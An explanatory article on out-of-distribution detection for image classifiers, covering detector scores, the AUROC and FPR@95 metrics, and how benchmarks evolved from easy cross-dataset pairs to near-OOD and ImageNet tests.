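# Near-OOD benchmarks and the OpenOOD evaluation suite

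## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input lies outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a neural network can be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes that include airplane, bird and truck. The network gives each class a probability, and the ten probabilities sum to 1. It has no output for an image that belongs to none of the classes, so if the photograph shows an apple, the probabilities still sum to 1 and a wrong class gets the highest one.

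A sensible output for the apple would be about 10% for every class. Networks seldom produce it, and the cause is the softmax function that performs the last step. Write $f_k(x)$ for the raw score, or logit, that the network computes for class $k$ on image $x$. The probability of that class is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The exponential in the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 yields a probability of 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the top-scoring digit was 91%.

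The person or software using a model's answers has reason to check a wrong answer given at 40% confidence, but not one given at 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel described such confident errors as silent failures, giving the example of a medical diagnosis model that stays highly confident on difficult cases when it should flag them for a human. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) gave the example of a car that may crash because it fails to recognise an object absent from its training images, whereas a system that identifies the object as unknown can warn the driver. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) grouped the open problems of machine learning safety under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They placed anomaly detection under monitoring, as a tool for warning human operators of hazards and flagging novel kinds of misuse, and named OOD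 detection as one of the research areas working on it. They also asked for detectors that catch most anomalies while raising few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms become desensitised to them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence on unfamiliar images, though far too high, tends to be lower than confidence on familiar ones. This difference makes detection possible, because comparing confidence can separate the two groups. A 2025 survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, credits the 2016 paper with formally introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection". The idea is related to older work on anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, a parallel line of research on rejecting unknown classes.

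### Which images count as out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the classes the classifier learned, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, an image of a bird is ID, and an image of an apple or a mountain is OOD.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the second version of a suite that tests many detectors under one protocol, gave a formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), which it said earlier work lacked. The definition compares distributions over pairs of an image and its label. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any fraction $\delta$ below 1, some region holds more than $\delta$ of its probability and essentially none of the reference's. This means the two hardly overlap. Because the label is part of the pair, an unknown class satisfies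 this definition however much its images resemble those of a known class. A detector, though, receives only the image. The ReAct paper (Sun and colleagues) noted that the difficulty of detection depends on how far apart the in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs are, and that if the two coincide, the best possible rule is a coin flip. A distribution can therefore be OOD under this definition even when a detector cannot tell from the pixels.

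A semantic shift is a change in which classes appear. A covariate shift is a change in how the images look while the classes stay the same, such as when images are blurrier, come from another source, or are drawings instead of photographs. A good classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. Standard OOD tests cover only semantic shift. Full-spectrum detection, as Zhang and colleagues call it, adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side of the test, where the detector should accept them.

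The distinction matters in practice because the two shifts usually occur together. Benchmark builders tend to take ID images from one dataset and OOD images from another, so a detector may respond to the change of source but not to the change of class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, raise this concern even about carefully inspected OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, the standard dataset of 1,000 classes, because the images come from outside the process that produced ImageNet. Their own benchmark avoids the problem by using mislabelled images from ImageNet itself.

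OOD images are called near-OOD if they resemble the ID images and far-OOD if they differ from them in both content and appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, OpenOOD's near-OOD group consists of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, and Tiny ImageNet. Both show everyday objects much as CIFAR-10 does. The far-OOD group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface textures (Textures) and scenes (Places365).

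Sorting by content does not work on ImageNet-1K, because its thousand varied classes leave few subjects that are clearly remote from all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD datasets by how well detectors performed on them and labeled the hard ones near-OOD. This is a reasonable way to build a graded test, but it means that near-OOD scores on ImageNet are lower than far-OOD scores partly by construction. The gap at the time of sorting is therefore weak evidence of anything, though it is still meaningful to ask whether detectors later improve at the same pace on both groups.

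Papers also differ in which datasets they label near-OOD and far-OOD. OpenOOD counts iNaturalist (photographs of living species) and OpenImage-O as far-OOD for ImageNet, while Li and colleagues list both as near-OOD because of semantic similarity. An average near-OOD score on ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets it includes.

### From a classifier to a detector

A detector computes one number for each image, the score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

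$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

This is OpenOOD's form, and in all the formulas here a higher score means the image is more OOD. Many of the papers that introduced the individual detectors use the opposite sign. Practitioners usually choose $\lambda$ from ID images alone, setting it to accept 95% of them, so they don't need to know in advance what the OOD images will look like.

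The detectors described here are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier, called the backbone, without retraining it. They use either its logits or its features. The features $h(x)$ are the activations of the network's next-to-last layer, a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarise the image. A linear layer then computes the logits from the features, $f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$.

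The simplest detector is the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which uses the confidence of the top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x).$$

It runs into trouble when there are many similar classes. A perfectly ordinary ID photograph of a dog may split its probability among several lookalike breeds, and the low top value then makes a familiar image look foreign. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the softmax and reading the largest logit directly:

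$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x).$$

On CIFAR-10, the change improved AUROC by only 0.14 points. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, and 50% is chance. With Places365 as the ID dataset, the change raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%, an improvement that had not shown up on small test beds.

The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, also works on the logits but uses all of them:

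$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

(The general form has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) A short derivation shows what the softmax throws away. Taking logarithms of the top softmax probability gives

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

On familiar images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy tends to be low. The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the two, so they partly cancel and the confidence loses much of the signal that each carries separately. For example, adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax output unchanged. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 network that was 100% confident on a CIFAR-10 image and 99% confident on a house number from SVHN, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

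The full results are more mixed than this single pair of images suggests. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images fell from 51% with MSP to 33% with energy. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on SVHN, the dataset in the illustration, it fell by about a point.

Distance-based detectors leave the logits aside and ask how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a Gaussian cloud in feature space, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share, and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud:

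$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance rescales the space so that a step of a given length counts for more in directions where the training features vary less. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, this score detected 55% of the OOD images at the usual threshold, against 32% for MSP. Adding a small perturbation to the input image and taking a weighted sum over several layers of the network raised this to 96%. However, when Sun, Guo and Li ran the method on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, its average AUROC was 55%, barely better than guessing. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting Gaussians to so many classes.

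Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, went after the Gaussian assumption itself. A statistical test on the features of their network rejected normality for every class. They dropped the clouds and kept only the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, after scaling every feature vector to length 1:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}.$$

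Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the scaled training vectors; for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, they used $k = 50$. The scaling matters, and so does having a backbone whose classes form compact groups. To get such a backbone, they trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Their results also show the difference between near and far OOD images. With that CIFAR-10 backbone, the detector let through an average of 11% of OOD images across five datasets of house numbers, scenes and textures, but 39% of those from CIFAR-100.

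Activation shaping edits the features before computing a score from them. Sun, Guo and Li, in the ReAct paper, had noticed that ID images produce a fairly even level of activation across the units of a ResNet-50's next-to-last layer, while OOD images produce scattered spikes, and that the spikes inflate the logits. ReAct caps them at a constant $c$:

$$\bar h_i(x) = \min(h_i(x),\, c).$$

The method then computes the energy score from the logits that $\bar h$ produces. With $c$ at the 90th percentile of ID activations, the cap reduced the share of iNaturalist images mistaken for ID from 56% to 20%. It also lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point, but using the unedited features to classify the images that the detector accepts can recover this loss.

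ASH, the method of *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), works at the other end of the scale. It removes a large share of an image's activations and lightly adjusts the remainder:

$$\bar h_i(x) = \begin{cases} g(h_i(x)) & \text{if } h_i(x) > t(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t(x)$ is a cut-off for that image and $g$ stands for the light adjustment. The energy score again does the rest.

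Many other detectors exist, but most of the 21 that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared in 2026 fall into the same families. Five use the logits, four reshape activations or weights, ten use the features, and two combine features with logits.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR@95

Plain accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector. If nearly every image is ID, a detector that never raises an alarm scores close to 100%. Researchers therefore mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. It has a simple interpretation, as the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image:

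$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big).$$

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80–90% is good, 70–80% is fair, and below 60% is a failure.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working system has to pick one. FPR@95 measures performance at a single threshold, the one that gives a true positive rate of 95%. At that threshold, 95% of the positive group is classified correctly, and FPR@95 is the share of the other group that is misclassified. Papers disagree about whether the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution group is positive.

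Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues count ID images as positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. Liu and colleagues and the nearest-neighbour paper also count ID images as positives, and Lee and colleagues report the complement of this second FPR@95, the share of OOD images caught. OpenOOD cites Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for counting OOD images as positives, though Hendrycks and Gimpel reported areas under precision-recall curves with each class as the positive.

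AUROC does not depend on which group is treated as positive, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the probability unchanged. FPR@95 can change a great deal. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A random OOD score minus a random ID score is then normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$. This difference is above zero about 81% of the time, so the AUROC is about 81%.

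Under the OOD-positive convention, the threshold must sit below 95% of OOD scores, at $2 - 1.645 \times 2 = -1.29$. About 90% of ID images score above that and are falsely flagged as OOD. Under the ID-positive convention, the threshold must sit above 95% of ID scores, at 1.645, and about 43% of OOD images fall below it and pass as ID. The detector and images are the same in both calculations. The OOD-positive figure is much worse because OOD scores are so spread out that some fall well within the range of ID scores, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of OOD images also flags almost all the others.

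Other spreads give other gaps. In the table, ID scores always have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| OOD scores | AUROC | FPR@95, OOD-positive | FPR@95, ID-positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 81% | 90% | 43% |
| mean 1.5, standard deviation 1 | 86% | 56% | 56% |
| mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 96% | 12% | 24% |

The two conventions agree when ID and OOD scores have equal spread. When the OOD scores have less spread, treating ID images as positive gives the worse figure. The conventions rank the detectors in the top two rows in opposite orders. The detector in the top row is better by 13 points if ID images are positive, but worse by 34 points if OOD images are.

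Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD images may be in use. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a set of 10,000 images contains 100 OOD images and 9,900 ID ones. With its threshold at 1.645, the detector in the top row correctly flags 57 of the OOD images and wrongly flags 495 of the ID ones, so roughly one alarm in ten is real. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had this kind of alarm fatigue in mind, and it occurs here even though the detector's AUROC counts as "good" on the rough scale. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC because precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as OOD images become rarer.

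In published results, the choice of which group counts as positive matters more often than the base rate, because nearly every paper on the subject reports FPR@95 and the column heading seldom shows which convention was used. The same detector on the same images can have an FPR@95 of 90% in one paper and 43% in another, so the figures are comparable only within one convention.

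## 2016–2021: easy dataset pairs and the first near-OOD tests

Testing a detector requires images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and in 2016 there was no standard collection of them. Earlier work on anomaly detection in deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary datasets, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel instead trained a classifier on one public dataset and took the OOD images from another. Anyone could easily repeat this test, and most papers of the next few years copied it.

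### The 2016 baseline experiment

The detector was MSP, the confidence of the top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers against random noise and SUN, which contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier against handwritten characters, letters in printed typefaces, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs and noise. MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against SUN and 91% for CIFAR-100 against SUN. For the digit classifier, AUROC ranged from 85% on the printed letters to 99% on uniform noise. Most of these scores count as excellent on the paper's own rough scale, even though MSP takes only one line of code.

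The same paper also included harder tests on text. A classifier trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts had to reject posts on the other five, and AUROC fell to 75%. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached only 61% on words from weblogs, though its average confidence on them was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel remarked that the weblog examples were unusually close to the training data. Examples from the same source were not always hard to detect, since AUROC on held-out subjects was 92% and 95% in two collections of news stories. Despite the early low scores, the image researchers who followed mostly adopted the cross-dataset pairs.

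### ODIN and the climb towards 100%

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to MSP and leaves the classifier as it is. It divides the logits by a large number $T$, the temperature, and it slightly alters the image before scoring it:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\tilde x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\tilde x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big).$$

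Here $\hat y$ is the top class and $p_{\hat y}(x;T)$ its probability at temperature $T$. An expansion for large $T$, with $N$ classes, explains the effect of the temperature:

$$p_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \left(N - \frac{A}{T} + \frac{B}{2T^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $A$ is the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, and $B$ is the sum of the squares of those gaps. Both tend to be larger for ID images, but $A$ raises their probability, while $B$ lowers it and so makes them harder to separate from OOD images. Because the formula divides $B$ by $T^2$, a temperature of 1,000 nearly removes it.

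The perturbation shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. This increases the log-probability by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger on ID images, so the same perturbation raises their log-probability more than that of OOD images.

ODIN was tested on Tiny ImageNet and on LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Because CIFAR classifiers take images of 32 by 32 pixels, each dataset had two versions, one made of random patches cut to that size and one of whole images shrunk to it. The table gives AUROC for a DenseNet, a common convolutional network.

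| OOD images | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, ODIN | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 95.3% | 99.1% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 94.1% | 98.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| LSUN, cropped | 94.8% | 98.2% | 83.7% | 96.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 95.4% | 99.2% | 70.6% | 91.5% |
| Uniform noise | 96.5% | 99.9% | 83.2% | 99.5% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was smaller on a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, where AUROC for the same pair rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

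Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this means searching over 21 values of $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset and ending up with a separate value for each. Someone deploying a detector has no sample of the unknown images it will encounter. Liang and colleagues did report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, which partly answers this objection.

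Later detectors closed most of the remaining gap to a perfect score. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) compares scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a house-number dataset that had become a standard OOD test set. MSP scored 89.9%, ODIN 96.7%, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues 99.1%, and a detector that uses Gram matrices of the network's feature maps 99.5%. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) reports 99.7% for CIFAR-10 against resized Tiny ImageNet and 99.9% for CIFAR-100 against cropped LSUN. Its method trains on an unlabelled mixture that includes the OOD test images themselves, so those two figures are little evidence of how well it detects images it has not seen before. Even without them, the best scores on such pairs were within a point of perfect, too high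 for the pairs to be useful in comparing good detectors.

### What made the pairs easy

Part of the reason is how the images were made. A random patch cut from a photograph often shows only part of an object, whereas a CIFAR image shows a whole one. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the image sets and found that the cropped sets tended to be further from CIFAR-100 than the resized ones, which they attributed to crops containing only local context. This is consistent with the table above, where both detectors did better on cropped images than on resized ones with the CIFAR-100 classifier.

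Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, criticised the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets for containing processing artefacts. Shrinking a large photograph by sampling scattered pixels, without first averaging neighbouring ones, leaves jagged edges and speckle. If the ID images were processed in a way that leaves fewer artefacts, a detector can separate the two groups by these flaws, whatever the pictures show.

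Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued against these dataset pairs in general. Noise, scenes and house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level image statistics, which are enough to tell them apart. Tiny ImageNet also shows objects, but it shares categories with CIFAR-10, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds, so a detector that scores perfectly on that pair must reject some dogs only because they come from a different dataset. They also noted that trivial baselines already performed reasonably well on the existing benchmarks.

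More fundamentally, Ahmed and Courville objected that the tests rewarded the wrong behaviour. A cross-dataset pair mixes covariate shift with semantic shift, so a detector can score highly by responding to differences in camera or image compression, which a deployed classifier should ignore. They also argued that OOD detection is meaningless until the task is specified. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should simply recognise the bed.

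Winkens and colleagues took a broader view of what counts as OOD. They wrote that, depending on the application, unfamiliar variation in either the objects or the imaging process could make an input OOD, so they wanted features that capture both. That seems right for some systems, such as one that must detect a failing sensor. It does not justify using the resized LSUN images as OOD test data, because no application needs to detect artifacts from careless resizing.

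### An easy pair that generative models failed

Another approach to detection replaces the classifier with a generative model, which learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the training images. The detector flags any image to which the model assigns a low density. This suits the task in principle, but according to Winkens and colleagues, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often gave house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. A threshold on likelihood would then accept the house numbers while rejecting the CIFAR-10 photographs.

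A toy calculation shows how this can happen even when the model fits its data perfectly. Suppose that every pixel value in the training images is independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the model has learned this exactly. An image whose pixel values have mean 0 and variance $s^2$ receives an average log-likelihood per value of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

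A typical training image has $s^2 = \sigma^2$. An image with half that variance has a log-likelihood 0.25 higher per value, or 768 higher in total for a CIFAR-sized colour image, which has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. Plain images score higher because they are near the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest, although almost no training images are there.

Real models are far more complicated, but an analysis in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) supports the same conclusion. For one family of models, the constant-volume version of the Glow network, the SVHN effect would persist for any parameter values. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than the content of the images. The paper does not call this a defect of generative models, and notes that other scores and modified training can still make them work as detectors.

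In these years, the easy pairs were most useful for diagnosing odd behaviour in density models. Ahmed and Courville accepted this use, though they wanted to retire the pairs as benchmarks. Failing to separate house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles counts seriously against a detector, but success is only weak evidence in its favour because crude image statistics are enough to tell them apart.

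### Holding out classes from one dataset

Ahmed and Courville recommended keeping the dataset fixed and changing only the class. They trained a classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, treated the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated this for every class. They did the same with STL-10, another ten-class dataset of objects. For finer distinctions they took five groups from ImageNet: 12 hound dogs, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. A classifier trained on five kinds of spider, for example, has to detect the sixth. One use they had in mind was a wildlife-cataloguing tool that should ask an expert about a possible new species.

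Because anomalies are rare in practice, they scored detectors by average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve, rather than AUROC. A random detector's average precision equals the share of anomalies in the test images, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. MSP averaged 34.9% across the ten held-out classes, and ODIN, with one fixed setting for all experiments, averaged 36.6%. MSP's scores varied widely by class. It scored 49.1% with deer held out but only 14.1% with automobiles held out, presumably because a network trained on trucks labels cars confidently. On the snakes, MSP scored 18.6%, compared with 11.1% for a random detector.

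Training the classifier to predict an image's rotation as a side task raised MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 to 40.2% and accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. Ahmed and Courville warned that accuracy alone does not guarantee better detection. Masking a random patch near the centre of each image raised accuracy to 96.3% but lowered average precision by half a point, to 34.4%. This supports the warning only weakly, because the drop is about the size of the variation between the three trials.

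Researchers in open-set recognition already commonly split datasets, training on some of the classes and using the others as the unknowns. Liang and colleagues had also tried this, dividing CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. With a DenseNet trained on the 80 classes, switching from MSP to ODIN raised AUROC from 83.4% to 96.2% on the easier test, cropped Tiny ImageNet, but only from 76.6% to 77.8% on the 20 held-out classes.

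Holding out classes requires training a new classifier for each split, so researchers cannot use a published network trained on all the classes, and the amount of training grows with the dataset. Ahmed and Courville also advised against relying on a single split, since it may happen to favour one method. Three trials for each of ten held-out classes means training 30 networks for every variant tested, and holding out the classes of ImageNet-1K one at a time would take 1,000 networks for a single trial. The splits therefore stayed small. The spider group had 7,800 training images and 300 test images, and with so few test images, small differences between detectors are uncertain.

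### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

An easier way to get similar-looking unknown classes, without splitting a dataset, was to train on all of CIFAR-10 and test against CIFAR-100, or the reverse. The two have no classes in common, but both consist of tiny photographs of everyday things from the same larger collection, so the image source changes little.

Winkens and colleagues made this pair the near end of a scale. They argued that near cases matter more in practice than far ones: a medical system will meet patients with unusual combinations of diseases more often than it meets a completely broken sensor. They also proposed a number for nearness, the confusion log probability. To compute it, they train five classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together, so that every class has a label. They then take the average probability that these classifiers give an OOD image to any of the ID classes:

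$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right),$$

where $D$ is the set of OOD test images, $C_{\text{in}}$ the ID classes and $c_k(x)$ the mean probability of class $k$ over the five classifiers. A value near 0 means that even a classifier trained on the OOD classes mistakes them for ID ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100's leopard scores −1.93 and its oak tree −5.34, which are probabilities of about 15% and 0.5%. CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but nothing like a tree.

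The detector scores that Winkens and colleagues assembled show how differently the pairs had behaved. All values are AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 (ID) vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (ID) vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.1% | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 77.2% | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.5% | 88.2% | 99.1% |
| Gram matrices | 67.9% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
| Winkens and colleagues | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

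MSP and the Mahalanobis detector differ by more than nine points on SVHN but by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, even though ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned on OOD images. The Gram-matrix detector would have ranked joint first on SVHN alone, but it came last on both CIFAR pairs.

Ordinary training rewards a network only for learning features that separate its own classes, and the features it ignores may be the ones that reveal an unknown class. Winkens and colleagues changed the training by adding a contrastive loss, which pulls altered copies of the same image together in feature space and pushes all other images away, so the network has to learn what distinguishes each image. They also used label smoothing, which keeps each class tightly clustered, and then fitted a Gaussian to each class. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, their network scored 63.9% with neither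 addition, 74.1% with label smoothing alone, 72.1% with the contrastive loss alone, and 78.3% with both.

That was a record by their account, 1.2 points above the 2016 baseline. Some of the remaining errors were understandable. The CIFAR-10 network accepted pickup trucks as trucks or automobiles, and buses as automobiles. A pickup truck is a truck in ordinary speech, so the detector is penalized there partly because of where the dataset builders drew the line between classes. Better training objectives also did not raise the figure much over the next year and a half. *Ranking Info Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2022), a contrastive method trained on CIFAR-100 alone, reached 77.8%.

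Pretraining on outside data made a much larger difference. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of millions of labelled images that contains ImageNet-1K, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. They read the features just before the final layer and applied two old detectors, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. A Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached an AUROC of 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The best earlier result they knew of was 85%, from a 2020 hybrid model. In the table, AUROC is for the same dataset pair, and accuracy is for CIFAR-100 classification.

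| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (BiT), smaller | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional (BiT), larger | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision Transformer with convolutional front end | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
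| Vision Transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Pretraining alone was not enough, since the smaller convolutional network was pretrained the same way and fell short of the earlier 85%. The larger convolutional network matched the Vision Transformer in accuracy but trailed it by more than five points in Mahalanobis AUROC, so architecture also mattered. To measure the effect of the labels, Fort and colleagues compared a transformer pretrained without labels to one pretrained with them, stopping the second one's fine-tuning early so that the two had almost equal accuracy. The transformer pretrained with labels had an AUROC about four points higher.

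It is unclear how much of this is detection of the unknown, because ImageNet includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. The pretrained network had therefore learned from labelled pictures of some of the "unknown" animals before the test. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 used no OOD images, as the protocol requires, but those classes were new only to the final classifier. The result shows that broad pretraining helps a detector with things the pretraining covered, but not whether it helps with other objects. Later research on large pretrained models faced the same difficulty. Fort and colleagues also tried a genomics test, where pretraining without labels raised AUROC from 66% to 77%, a similar gain that still left detection far from perfect.

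Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few labelled examples of the unknown classes. One image per class raised the CIFAR score to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. They defend this for teams willing to collect a few known outliers to improve safety. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) objects that exposure to OOD samples violates the original intention of the task. The defence is sound for hazards that engineers can name in advance, but a score obtained this way measures recognition of named classes and should not be listed in the same column as the 96%.

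Fort and colleagues also sorted images from the two datasets by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. They looked for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is easier than remembering a hundred, and did not claim that this was the best a person could do. Even so, a network had matched their score on the field's hardest common image test within about a year of the 78% record. By then the pair left little more room for improvement than SVHN did.

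Researchers kept using the small datasets because experiments on them take little compute. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) still evaluates its detector with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, against baselines from OpenOOD's implementation. CIFAR experiments can expose a broken method quickly, and tests on the CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 pair showed that years of progress on far-OOD detection barely transferred to near-OOD detection. But CIFAR results are a poor guide to how methods perform on classifiers with a thousand classes and full-sized photographs. MaxLogit's large gain appeared only with Places365 as the ID dataset, so a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have discarded the method.

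## 2019–2022: out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet classifiers

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) measured how much harder detection becomes as the number of classes grows. They drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 classes from ImageNet-1K, trained the same 101-layer convolutional network on each subset, and used MSP as the detector. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP wrongly accepted 17% of OOD images when the network had 50 classes and 77% when it had 1,000. They attribute this to the boundary between the unknown and all the known classes, which gets more complicated as classes are added.

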